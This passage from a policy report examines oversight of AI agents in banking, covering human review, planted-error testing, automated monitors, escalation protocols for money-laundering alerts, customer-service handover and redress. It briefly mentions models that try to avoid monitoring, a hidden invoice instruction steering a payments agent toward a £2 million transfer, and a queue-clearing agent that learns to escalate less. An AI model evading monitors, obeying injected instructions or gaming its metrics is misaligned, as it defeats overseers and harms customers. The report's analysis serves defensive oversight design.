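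The Asian Banker describes a case from the FSB's draft in which a large bank's fraud team reviews every detection rule that an agent proposes. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. The rules evidently work, but to judge what the team's review adds, one would also need to know how many rules the team rejected and whether it was right to reject them.

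Evidence from other fields is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. The staff had other information about the families, and many payment reviewers lack comparable information. In hospitals, van der Sijs and colleagues reported in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, often because the alerts were irrelevant.

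### Whether oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies still make flawed algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of explaining why it should use the algorithm at all.

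*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, found that customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation than when it came from the AI alone. This was mainly because they liked having a human involved, not because they thought the banker improved the advice. The advice was sound, so the customers benefited, but the banker's involvement would also have led more of them to follow poor advice.

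Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. An applicant with an unusual income, for example, may need someone to listen to an explanation. This is a good reason to keep people in lending decisions, but a much weaker one for having them approve supplier payments, which do not require empathy.

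Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan. Financial supervisors are well placed to demand such evidence because they already examine firms' controls. The objection is strongest against rules that accept a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, and much weaker against rules that make the firm show how many errors the reviewer catches.

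### Ways to measure and improve reviews

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A bank could mix false invoices with genuine ones and have the payment system block any false ones that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 60% and 78%.

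The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the programming experiment, participants corrected 75% of the hidden errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A bank that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Banks should instead copy errors from past incidents and tests of the agent.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wrong payments may be rarer still. Planting errors could keep reviewers more alert, but a test day with many planted errors would overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day.

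Reviewers' alertness after a visible failure may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a bank needs to plant errors regularly, because an annual exercise would do little.

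Telling reviewers how they did may help more. Participants corrected 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could explain some of the improvement. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clear guidance on when to override an AI.

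Such data could also supply the missing incentive. The FSB's draft suggested performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. These should penalize blocking correct payments as well as reward catching errors, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Limits on volume give reviewers time to check each payment. A reviewer who handles 400 payments an hour has nine seconds for each. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error. More time would not have been enough for participants who made only general checks. Reviewers also need to know which errors are likely, and the bank needs enough reviewers to keep its queues short.

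The evidence for rotating reviewers is mostly indirect. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for rare signals and found that they missed more after the first half hour, which favours short shifts. Moving reviewers between agents might also interrupt the trust that grows as an agent keeps getting things right. But a newcomer knows less about the suppliers and their usual invoices, so a bank should rotate in experienced reviewers rather than whoever is free.

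Checking a sample of approved cases afterwards works well for common errors, such as a complaints agent's misreading of the refund policy, but is much less useful for rare ones. If one payment in 500 is wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, about 6 in every 10,000 approved payments are still wrong. A random sample of 1,000 then has a 55% chance of containing no errors. The bank can improve the odds by sampling risky payments more heavily. Unlike planted errors, sampling can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The sample should include cases where reviewers overrode the agent, since the lending experiment found that people's overrides can introduce bias of their own.

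### AI systems that monitor agents

Because human review is hard to scale, the FSB's draft described "AI-in-the-loop", in which an AI system raises alerts and people respond to them. According to The Asian Banker, the draft added that monitoring an agent's intermediate steps may sometimes require another agent. IOSCO's toolkit reports that some member authorities are themselves experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which it calls "AI as a judge".

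The main benefits of an automated monitor are speed and coverage. If an agent makes 400 payments an hour, with 50 steps for each, it takes 20,000 steps an hour. A monitor can check them all, compare each account number with the supplier's record and hold a suspicious payment before the money leaves. Fatigue does not affect it, and the bank can test it on thousands of planted errors overnight.

But a monitor produces false alarms. Suppose it checks 100,000 payments, of which 200 are wrong. It catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct payments. Reviewers receive 180 real alerts and 1,996 false ones. They have far fewer payments to check, but more than nine in ten alerts are false, and they may start dismissing them as the doctors did.

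The other 20 errors never reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognise 70% of the 180 errors that the monitor flags, the bank stops 126 of the 200. It would stop 140 if the same reviewers could check every payment equally well. The monitor saves a lot of work, but because it only filters the payments that people review, it can only reduce the number of errors they could catch.

Shared weaknesses can make the monitor much less effective than its test results suggest. If it runs on the same language model as the agent, both may misread the same refund policy, and an instruction hidden in an invoice may mislead both. Even different models often make the same mistakes, as the tests on software repairs showed. If both systems rely on a supplier register that contains a false account number, using different models will not help. Researchers have also found that some models try to avoid monitoring.

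The FSB's draft says that, in testing, comparing two models is most useful when they draw on different data or methods. The same applies to monitors. A simple program that compares account numbers with details the supplier confirmed by telephone may catch errors that a second language model would miss.

A bank can measure the overlap by planting errors that its agent has actually made and counting how many the monitor misses.

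## Escalation protocols and their use in compliance work

A warning from an agent, or from the system that monitors it, helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. An escalation protocol is the fixed procedure for passing the case to that person, and an intervention threshold triggers it. If the threshold requires the payments agent to ask before sending £50,000, the protocol determines whom it asks, how long it waits and what it does if nobody answers. A bank with a sensible threshold can still lose the money if the request goes to an employee on holiday and the agent treats an hour's silence as approval.

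A complete protocol has six parts, shown here for an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the escalation | The agent finds payments with no apparent business reason |
| Recipient | Who gets the case, and who replaces them | An investigator, or the team's manager if the investigator is away |
| Time limit | How long the recipient has | Two working days, after which the case moves to the manager |
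| Waiting state | What the agent does in the meantime | It holds the payment and continues with other alerts |
| Record | What the firm keeps | The evidence, the agent's reasons, the decision and the times |
| Notice to an authority | When the firm must tell someone outside | Once the bank decides that the activity is suspicious |

An escalated case needs a default in case nobody replies. For a payment that the bank cannot recall, the safe default is to keep holding it. But an honest customer may lose a house purchase because of the delay, so if the first person doesn't reply within a time limit, the case should go to a second person.

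An escalation can also go to the wrong person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, covers the rare case in which the bank's president or a director is under suspicion. The bank should then inform senior staff who are not involved, instead of following its usual policy of notifying the president or director. An agent that sends every case to the same person would alert that person even when they are the suspect.

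### From alert to report

Banks needed escalation protocols for money laundering decades before they had agents, and the law fixes several of the parts for them. At an American bank, a case usually takes this path:

1. Monitoring software or an employee notices unusual activity and creates an alert.
2. An investigator compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer.
3. The investigator writes up the findings and recommends whether to report them.
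4. A final decision maker, either one person or a committee, decides.
5. The bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and informs its board.

An agent can do much of the second and third steps, and American law does little to stop a bank from giving it the fourth. The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), places the duty to report on "the bank" and does not mention a human reviewer. It applies to transactions of at least $5,000 that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect are linked to crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025), a law firm's guidance for small banks, recommends that a person sign off every report, but its advice is not binding. However, the law on anti-money-laundering programmes says that "persons in the United States"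 must perform the duty to run them. The banks that commented on those words were worried about their overseas staff (FinCEN, 2026).

British law makes individuals responsible for reporting suspected money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects it must tell the bank's nominated officer, who must report it to the National Crime Agency if they share the suspicion. Either can go to prison for failing to do so. An AI agent can draft the report but cannot serve as the nominated officer. The employee's duty covers only information that has come to them, so if an agent reads an alert and closes it, the information may have reached no one. In that case, no individual risks prosecution for missing it, though the bank must still have adequate controls.

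The European Union's new Anti-Money LaunderingRegulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use AI to help decide whether to accept or keep a customer, or how closely to check one, but only with "meaningful human intervention". The regulation does not list closing an alert among these decisions.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The bank | The nominated officer | The compliance officer |
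| Deadline | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | As soon as practicable | Promptly |
| A suspicious payment in the meantime | No general duty to hold it | The bank needs the agency's consent, which the agency has seven working days to refuse | The bank holds it until it has reported, and may proceed if it hears nothing for three working days |
| Record of a decision not to report | Not required | Industry guidance expects one | Required for five years |

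An agent that works for the same bank in New York, London and Frankfurt therefore needs a different waiting state in each city. In all three, it must avoid revealing to the customer that the bank has filed a report. American authorities explained in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that a delay could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Since an agent cannot disclose a report it has never seen, the simplest protection is to deny customer service agents access to the report files.

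The protocol needs a separate, faster route for cases that cannot wait in a queue. If money laundering is still going on, an American bank must telephone law enforcement immediately, and the FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, also requires a call to its regional office.

Agents also make it harder to know when the 30 days begin. The FFIEC manual explains that an automated flag does not start the 30 days, which begin only when a review gives the bank reason to suspect a crime. That made sense when software raised the flag and a person did the review. But an agent may investigate the customer, conclude that the payments have no lawful purpose and write down its reasons. If that counts as a review, a case that then waits 20 days for an investigator has only 10 days left. A cautious bank would count the 30 days from the date of the agent's note.

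### What banks and authorities have published

Banks and authorities have published very little about how well agents do this work. The FSB draft reports that some medium and large institutions use generative AI in money-laundering investigations, where it combines information from several sources and writes the narrative. They describe significant time savings but give no figures. Ruppert's article for FINRA lists "Trade and AML Surveillance Agents" among the types that firms are beginning to explore, also without results. ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering.)

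Better figures exist for related systems, such as the agent that proposes card fraud rules. In 2023, HSBC and Google reported that a machine-learning system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's earlier rules, with 60% fewer alerts. HSBC's system flags customers for people to investigate, so its results show that AI can improve flagging but not that an agent can handle the investigation.

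Fraud is also easier to measure than money laundering, because a customer whose card is misused usually complains and the bank soon learns what it missed. A money launderer has no reason to complain when a payment goes through. That may be why nobody has published the most important figure for an escalation protocol, the share of truly suspicious cases that the agent closes.

### An invented example

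Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are truly suspicious. An agent investigates every alert, escalating 95% of the suspicious cases and wrongly escalating 10% of the other 9,900. These figures are invented.

Each day, the agent escalates 95 real cases and 990 false ones, so under 9% of the 1,085 cases reviewers receive are real. At 15 minutes each, these cases take about 271 hours, which is a full day's work for 34 people. Without the agent, the bank would need about 313 people to investigate every alert. However, the 8,915 alerts the agent closes each day include 5 real cases that it misses.

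The bank could change the trigger so that the agent escalates on weaker suspicion, or only on stronger suspicion. The outer rows of this table show invented rates for those two choices.

| Trigger | Suspicious cases escalated | False cases escalated | Total | Suspicious cases missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 80 | 297 (3%) | 377 | 20 | 12 |
| Middle | 95 | 990 (10%) | 1,085 | 5 | 34 |
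| Loose | 99 | 2,970 (30%) | 3,069 | 1 | 96 |

Moving from the tight trigger to the middle one brings in 15 more suspicious cases a day and requires 22 more reviewers. The loose trigger brings in only 4 more a day than the middle one but requires another 62 reviewers, so each extra case takes more than 15 working days of review, ten times as many as in the first step. Reviewers who see 30 false cases for every real one will also probably recognise fewer of the real ones.

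Improving the agent helps more than moving the trigger. If the agent still caught 95 suspicious cases but wrongly escalated only 5% of the rest, the bank would need 19 reviewers instead of 34, without missing more crime.

### Reviewer capacity

The number of reviewers matters as much as the trigger. If the bank adopted the loose trigger but kept its 34 reviewers, 3,069 cases would arrive each day and the team could handle only 1,088. Assuming that alerts arrive and the team works every day, a new case would have to wait about a month for review after 17 days of this. The agent would find more crime, but the bank would take increasingly long to report it.

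Even with the middle trigger, 34 reviewers are too few, because a bank that staffs for the average day will nearly always have a queue. A team of 34 can clear only three more cases a day than arrive on average, so it would need about a month to catch up after one day with 100 extra cases. With 38 reviewers, the team could clear the same backlog in a day.

A bank can easily shrink its review queue by narrowing its escalation criteria, but the FFIEC manual tells examiners that a bank should not tailor the volume of alerts and investigations solely to its existing staff. Under a reform that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, a bank that consistently fails to carry out its controls because it lacks resources would have a material failure in its programme, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

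An examiner can compare the dates of changes to the escalation trigger with the length of the review queue to see whether the bank made the trigger less sensitive when its staff were busy. This check does not require understanding how the agent works. Examiners should also scrutinize any cap on how many cases the agent may escalate per hour, because a cap does not reduce the number of cases that warrant escalation. If the bank cannot review every case promptly, the agent should rank the cases so that staff review the most suspicious first, and the bank should record how long the others wait.

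### Cases that the agent closes

Reviewers can correct the agent when they work through a case it escalated, but nobody corrects it when it closes one. In the example, about one closed alert in 1,800 is suspicious, so rechecking 500 random closed alerts a day would take 16 more people and find a missed case roughly every four days. The bank can find more missed cases with the same effort by concentrating on high-risk customers and on alerts that the agent nearly escalated.

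The bank can also mix in old cases that it reported. If the agent escalates 285 out of 300 of them, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between 92% and 97%. But the old cases include only laundering that somebody noticed, so they cannot be used to measure how the agent would handle a method the bank has never detected.

The United States has made these checks easier to skip. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank supervisors, confirmed that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to report. If a bank chooses to document one, a short statement will usually be enough. This was meant to save investigators' time, which is reasonable when a person has to write each note. An agent can write the notes with almost no investigator time, and without them the bank would struggle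 to find out later why the agent closed 8,915 alerts that day. Supervisors could keep the exemption for people and still expect records from agents.

FinCEN's April proposal would place more trust in banks. Once a bank has properly established its programme, supervisors could take certain actions only for the most serious deficiencies (FinCEN, 2026). The proposal would also give banks credit for using AI effectively (Paul, Weiss, *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, 2026). In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the programme rules as proposals. These included a matching one from the Federal Reserve that would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures.

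Banks should not assume that an agent's mistakes would be excused. A clerk who misunderstands a type of trade payment closes a few cases wrongly, but an agent with the same misunderstanding wrongly closes every such case at the bank, which is a systemic failure from the first day.

### Agents judged on clearing the queue

The compliance agent's manager sees its task as clearing the queue of alerts. If the bank measures the agent by how many alerts it closes per hour, or by how rarely it escalates one to a reviewer, an agent that closes every alert will score highest. FINRA's warning about badly designed rewards applies directly to these measures.

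Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because it can rank a useless agent above a useful one. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time. The agent in the example catches 95 of the 100 suspicious cases but is right only 90% of the time because of its 990 false alarms.

Feedback from reviewers can cause the same problem more slowly. The FSB draft suggests that systems learn from the decisions of the people who oversee them, which is sensible in general. But reviewers see only escalated cases and reject more than nine in ten of them. The agent would constantly be corrected for escalating too much and almost never for escalating too little, so it could learn to escalate less and less. The bank needs to add missed cases to the feedback, drawn from its checks of closed alerts and from old reports, and give them much more weight than false alarms.

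### Compliance agents that check other agents

Banks may also use compliance agents to check the work of trading and sales agents. European and British rules generally keep compliance staff out of the activities they monitor, because people are poor judges of their own work and of colleagues with whom they share bonuses. An agent receives no bonus but can still lack independence.

Suppose a sales agent recommends a risky fund to a retired customer and writes a note explaining why the fund suits her. A compliance agent built on the same model then reviews the note. Because the same model produced the reasoning, the compliance agent is likely to accept it and not escalate the case to a person.

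Using a different model for the compliance agent than for the sales agent helps, but giving it different evidence may help more. The compliance agent could use the customer's file to assess how much she can afford to lose before it sees the sales agent's note. The bank should also stop the sales agent from writing to the records, instructions or memory that the compliance agent uses.

The escalation must then go to someone outside the sales team, for the same reason that a suspicion about the bank's president should not go to the president. The FSB draft applies this principle to staff, advising firms to assign people to monitor a deployed system who did not help design or develop it.

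### Telling the authorities about the agent itself

A suspicious activity report concerns a customer. Other laws, written mostly with cyber attacks and outages in mind, determine when a firm must report failures of its own systems.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. A firm must report a major incident in its computer systems in three stages. It sends the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the second. In general, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or passes two of several other thresholds. These include harm to more than 10% of the service's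 clients, losses above €100,000 and a duration of more than 24 hours.

These deadlines matter only if the agent's failure counts as an incident. DORA defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A compliance agent going offline for a day may well qualify. If the agent runs normally but misreads a policy and closes every alert about one country for a day, it could let through far more crime. Yet the firm has a good argument that it need not report this second failure under DORA, because no system failed and no data leaked or disappeared. The AI Act's 15-day reporting duty does not cover it either, because money-laundering checks are not on the Act's list of high-risk financial uses.

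Under DORA, incidents with the same apparent cause that happen at least twice in six months count together, so a firm cannot avoid reporting a recurring fault merely because each occurrence was small.

A near-miss is even less likely to count. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, the payments agent tries to send £2 million abroad and the payment system blocks the transfer. Because this caused no harm, DORA would generally require the firm to record the event as a cyber threat if it is significant, but would let the firm decide whether to notify anyone. American banks must report serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours, but only those that involve actual harm. Britain's rule is broader because firms must also immediately tell the FCA about certain serious matters that "may occur in the foreseeable future". The blocked transfer could therefore count if it exposed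 a weakness that threatened serious harm to customers.

The FSB draft encourages firms to share AI incidents and near-misses with one another through secure channels, such as the industry's information-sharing centres. Sharing is voluntary, and firms have an obvious reason to withhold incidents in which their agents embarrassed them.

There is a good case for requiring firms to report some near-misses to supervisors. Parts of the industry want evidence of a problem before anyone writes principles for agents, and a blocked transfer provides evidence without anyone being harmed. Aviation has worked this way since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and others. The US aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

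The main objection to near-miss reporting is the volume of reports. An agent may run into its permissions hundreds of times a day without any danger, and a supervisor who asked for every blocked action would have an even larger alert queue than the bank's. Firms might also log less if every entry created a duty to report. A narrower trigger would avoid most of these problems by requiring a report only if a single control had prevented a loss large enough to be reportable. The £2 million transfer would qualify if only the payment limit had stopped it, but an attempt to refund £101 against a £100 limit would not.

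## Customer service agents: handover to a person and redress

A customer service agent may have to hand over to a person mid-conversation, while the customer is upset, confused or in a hurry, whereas a compliance agent passes difficult cases to investigators whom the customer never meets. If the customer service agent carries on instead, the customer may be the only person able to notice a mistake.

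### What changes when an agent can act

A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead customers, but they still have to act on the answer themselves and can check it first. The research company Yonder surveyed consumers online for the Mills review in April 2026. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* found that, depending on the product, 62% to 80% of people who had used AI to help choose a financial product compared its advice with other sources.

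An agent that acts removes this check. If it sends a refund to an old account, the money leaves before the customer reads the message. If it cancels an insurance policy by mistake, the customer may be uninsured for weeks without knowing. If it settles a complaint, the customer may accept £50 for a £500 loss and think the matter is closed.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that NatWest was testing agentic AI to investigate and analyse complaints. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible requests from start to finish, but to keep people involved in complex complaints, disputed transactions and possible fraud.

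### From information to advice

British rules treat an agent's answers differently depending on how personal they are. Information is a fact about a product or rule that is the same for everyone. Guidance explains or narrows the options without recommending one to a particular customer. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on the customer's circumstances, and a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to give it. Targeted support falls between guidance and advice, and involves an authorised firm suggesting something designed for a group of customers with common characteristics.

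One conversation can include all of these except targeted support. Suppose a 58-year-old woman writes to her pension provider's agent. Her husband has just died, she is £6,000 behind on the mortgage, and she wants her whole £40,000 pension paid out today. When she asks how much tax she would pay, the agent gives her information by replying that a quarter is usually tax-free and the rest counts as income. She then asks what other people do about mortgage arrears, and the agent gives guidance by listing options such as asking the lender for lower payments or making a smaller withdrawal.

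She then mentions her salary of £30,000 and asks what she should do. If the agent answers that someone in her position should take the whole pension now, it has given a personal recommendation. Each reply was a natural response to her question, so the shift to advice may go unnoticed. A disclaimer at the start of the chat would not help much, because the legal test concerns the substance of the reply.

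The provider could use separate software to check each reply for a recommendation before the customer sees it, and to pass the customer to a qualified adviser when it finds one. Firms told Mills that they face restrictions on personal support that general-purpose AI tools do not. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament in October that the boundary may eventually have to move, according to Legal 500. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, covers technology providers as well as financial firms. It lists financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation, whatever the business calls itself, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

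### What British and American law already require

Under the Consumer Duty, British firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty also covers whether products suit their buyers and are fair value, whether customers understand what the firm tells them, and whether they get the support they need.

If the pension provider measures its agent by how quickly it resolves requests, the agent scores best by paying out the £40,000 at once. But £30,000 of that would be taxable on top of the customer's salary, costing her about £7,900 in income tax at English rates. She needs only £6,000, and many pension plans would let her take that much tax-free and leave the rest invested. Her mortgage lender must also consider ways to help, such as accepting lower payments for a while.

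The tax bill is foreseeable harm because the agent can calculate it from figures she has given. Her objective is to keep her home, and emptying the pension is only one way to do that. A provider that paid out without explaining both points would probably breach the Duty, even if everything the agent told her was true.

Refusing to pay would also be wrong, because the Duty forbids unreasonable barriers and does not require firms to protect customers from every poor decision. She can still withdraw the money once she understands the tax and the alternatives. A more specific rule requires the provider to warn her about the risks and offer to book an appointment with Pension Wise, a free government-backed guidance service. The agent may not skip this offer to save time, though she may decline the appointment.

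The provider should also test whether customers understand such warnings. National Law Review describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new versions on a sample of customers, who found them clearer. It would have been better to ask those customers what the replies entitled them to, since people can find a reply clear and still misunderstand it.

US law places no general duty on firms to deliver good outcomes. An American of the same age who withdrew $40,000 from an individual retirement account would usually owe income tax plus an extra 10%, or $4,000. If a broker's agent recommended that she sell investments to fund the withdrawal, the federal Regulation Best Interest would require the recommendation to be in her best interest. That rule would not apply if the agent only carried out her instruction, whereas the British Duty covers both cases.

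American law is more specific about errors in electronic payments. Under Regulation E, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate an error a customer reports, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money in the meantime. Federal law also bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has cut back its enforcement since 2025, but state attorneys general can enforce this ban too.

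These laws already apply to automated service. In 2022, two federal regulators fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits, and the bank also had to compensate customers. The Bureau found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations of reported fraud with a simple automated filter, which wrongly denied claims and froze accounts. The filter was not an AI agent, but an agent that rejected disputed payments without investigating them would break the same rule.

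### When an agent must hand over

A supervisor could require firms to hand a customer over to a person in four situations.

| Trigger | How the firm detects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | From the customer's words, or a button | The queue may be so long that the customer gives up |
| Signs of vulnerability | From messages and account history | Customers may hide their difficulties |
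| Disputed facts | The customer contradicts the bank's records | The agent may treat the records as proof |
| An irreversible act | The payment or account system blocks it until a person approves | The firm may leave an action off the list |

Since June 2026, European Union law has given consumers a right to reach a person if they deal with a chatbot or similar tool before buying a financial service at a distance. After the purchase, they have this right only in justified cases.

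Vulnerable customers have the most to gain from such a right. Mondaq's *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes* reports research by The Payments Association, an industry body, showing that vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely as others to abandon a banking or payment task because a digital or AI tool had failed them. They wanted easier access to a person, but did not want firms to use less AI.

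Recognising vulnerability is harder, and human staff do not do it especially well. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* examined how firms treat vulnerable customers. According to Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025), 74% of vulnerable customers who told their firm about their situation said that staff asked the right questions, but only 58% said the firm acted to support them. Many others found it hard to tell the firm because they were embarrassed or afraid of being treated differently.

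An agent might do better than tired staff at spotting vulnerable customers because it can check every message for the same signs of vulnerability. The Paypers reports that the FCA praised a firm whose chatbot uses a regularly updated list of these signs to flag customers for human advisers. Neither the FCA nor the firm appears to have published how many vulnerable customers the chatbot misses, so a supervisor cannot yet say how well this flagging works.

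The trigger for handover must also be narrower than the FCA's definition of vulnerability. The Payments Association found that 59% of British adults meet that definition, which covers poor health, low financial resilience and recent bereavement. Handing them all over would send most customers to a person, even for a change of address. A better trigger would combine a sign of vulnerability with a decision that could do serious harm.

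The pension customer has not asked for a person, and nobody disputes the facts. The agent might recognise her distress, or it might treat her urgency as a reason to hurry. The handover trigger for irreversible acts applies however the agent interprets her messages. The British tax authority has said that customers generally cannot undo a tax-free lump sum by paying it back, so the provider's payment system should hold the withdrawal until an employee has checked it.

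That employee should receive the whole conversation, so that the customer does not have to explain again that her husband has died.

### How service agents perform in tests

Tau-bench is the best-known test of service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent has to resolve the request with software tools while following a company's policy. In the banking version, the agent starts without the rules and has to find them in about 700 linked policy documents.

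*Learning on the Job* (2026), a study from July, gives published scores of around 25% for leading models on a single try at banking tasks. Even when the agent received the right documents at the start, the best models completed only about 40% of tasks, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. Models released since then probably do better.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is, so Tau-bench reports how many tasks an agent completes in every one of several tries. A bank's customers would reasonably expect the same answer to the same question, but if an agent handles a request correctly 90% of the time, the chance that eight customers in a row who make that request all get the right result is 43%.

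*J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of tau-bench, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks that nobody could solve or that have no single right answer, so some of the recorded failures result from flawed tasks. It also reports that tau-bench's way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are, which means they rank too high.

The kind of failure matters more to a supervisor than the total number of failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures that customer service tasks tend to reveal: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. An unfinished transaction usually delays the customer, but a payment that breaks the policy may cost money. A bank should report these two kinds of failure separately.

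Newer tests also count stopping or asking as a success. In *FraudBench* (2026), the caller is a fraudster, and the right result may be to refuse, escalate or leave a fraud control in place. *Bank-World* (2026) has 50 banking tasks, including a refund that lacks instructions from an account's co-owner. The agent passes that part only if it asks the bank's operations department for those instructions. An agent trained only to complete requests could do well on tau-bench but badly on these tasks.

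Most of the simulated customers are calmer than the woman with the mortgage arrears. He et al. (2025) gave simulated customers traits such as impatience and found that leading models' performance fell by 2% to 30%. Banks should therefore include upset and confused customers in their own tests.

### Companies that brought people back

The Swedish bank and payments company Klarna relied on automated service to replace staff, then partly reversed that decision. In 2024, it reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and that customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

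Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to its business.

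Neither company published how often its system gave customers wrong answers, so these cases are weak evidence about accuracy. They do show that the number and length of conversations are poor measures of service, because a customer who gives up after two minutes is counted the same as one who gets the right answer in two minutes.

### Correcting an error for everyone

Redress normally aims to put a customer in the position they would have been in without the error. The pension provider cannot usually reverse the withdrawal, so it would have to compensate her instead. If she would otherwise have taken only £6,000 tax-free, the calculation starts with the £7,900 of tax. The provider would then subtract the tax she would have paid on later withdrawals and add any investment growth she lost.

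To get redress, a customer must first realise that something went wrong. Mills adds that the firm needs records of what happened and must understand the agent's decision well enough to explain it, and that the customer needs a clear way to complain. If the firm rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. An agent should not make the final decision on a complaint about its own conduct.

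Other customers may have suffered the same error without complaining. If a firm finds it has caused foreseeable harm, the Consumer Duty requires it to take appropriate action, including redress where appropriate, even if no one has complained. In July 2026, the FCA published a review of how firms monitor customers' outcomes. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) notes that smaller firms may use fewer measures but must still be able to show how they identify and deal with harm.

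Agents make this search easier in one way, because a firm can keep a complete record of every conversation. Suppose the pension agent has wrongly told some customers that withdrawals are tax-free. The provider searches 50,000 conversations by model version, topic and the policy document the agent used, and finds 1,200 with the error. But the agent worded its answers differently each time, so the search may have missed others.

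To check, the provider could read a random sample of the other 48,800 conversations. If it reads 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain the error, but that could still be almost 490 customers. To bring that number below 50, it would have to read about 2,900 conversations without finding an error. A supervisor could ask for this calculation before accepting a firm's claim that it has found every affected customer.

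### Who pays

As in the broker example, the firm compensates its customers whoever caused the error. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied the same principle to Air Canada, whose chatbot had misled a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

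Customers who rely on a general-purpose AI tool instead may have no one to claim from. When Yonder asked people what they could do if investment advice from a tool such as ChatGPT went wrong, only 40% knew they would have no formal way to get redress. Among people who already used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed they could take the case to the Ombudsman or had a right to have their complaint considered fairly.

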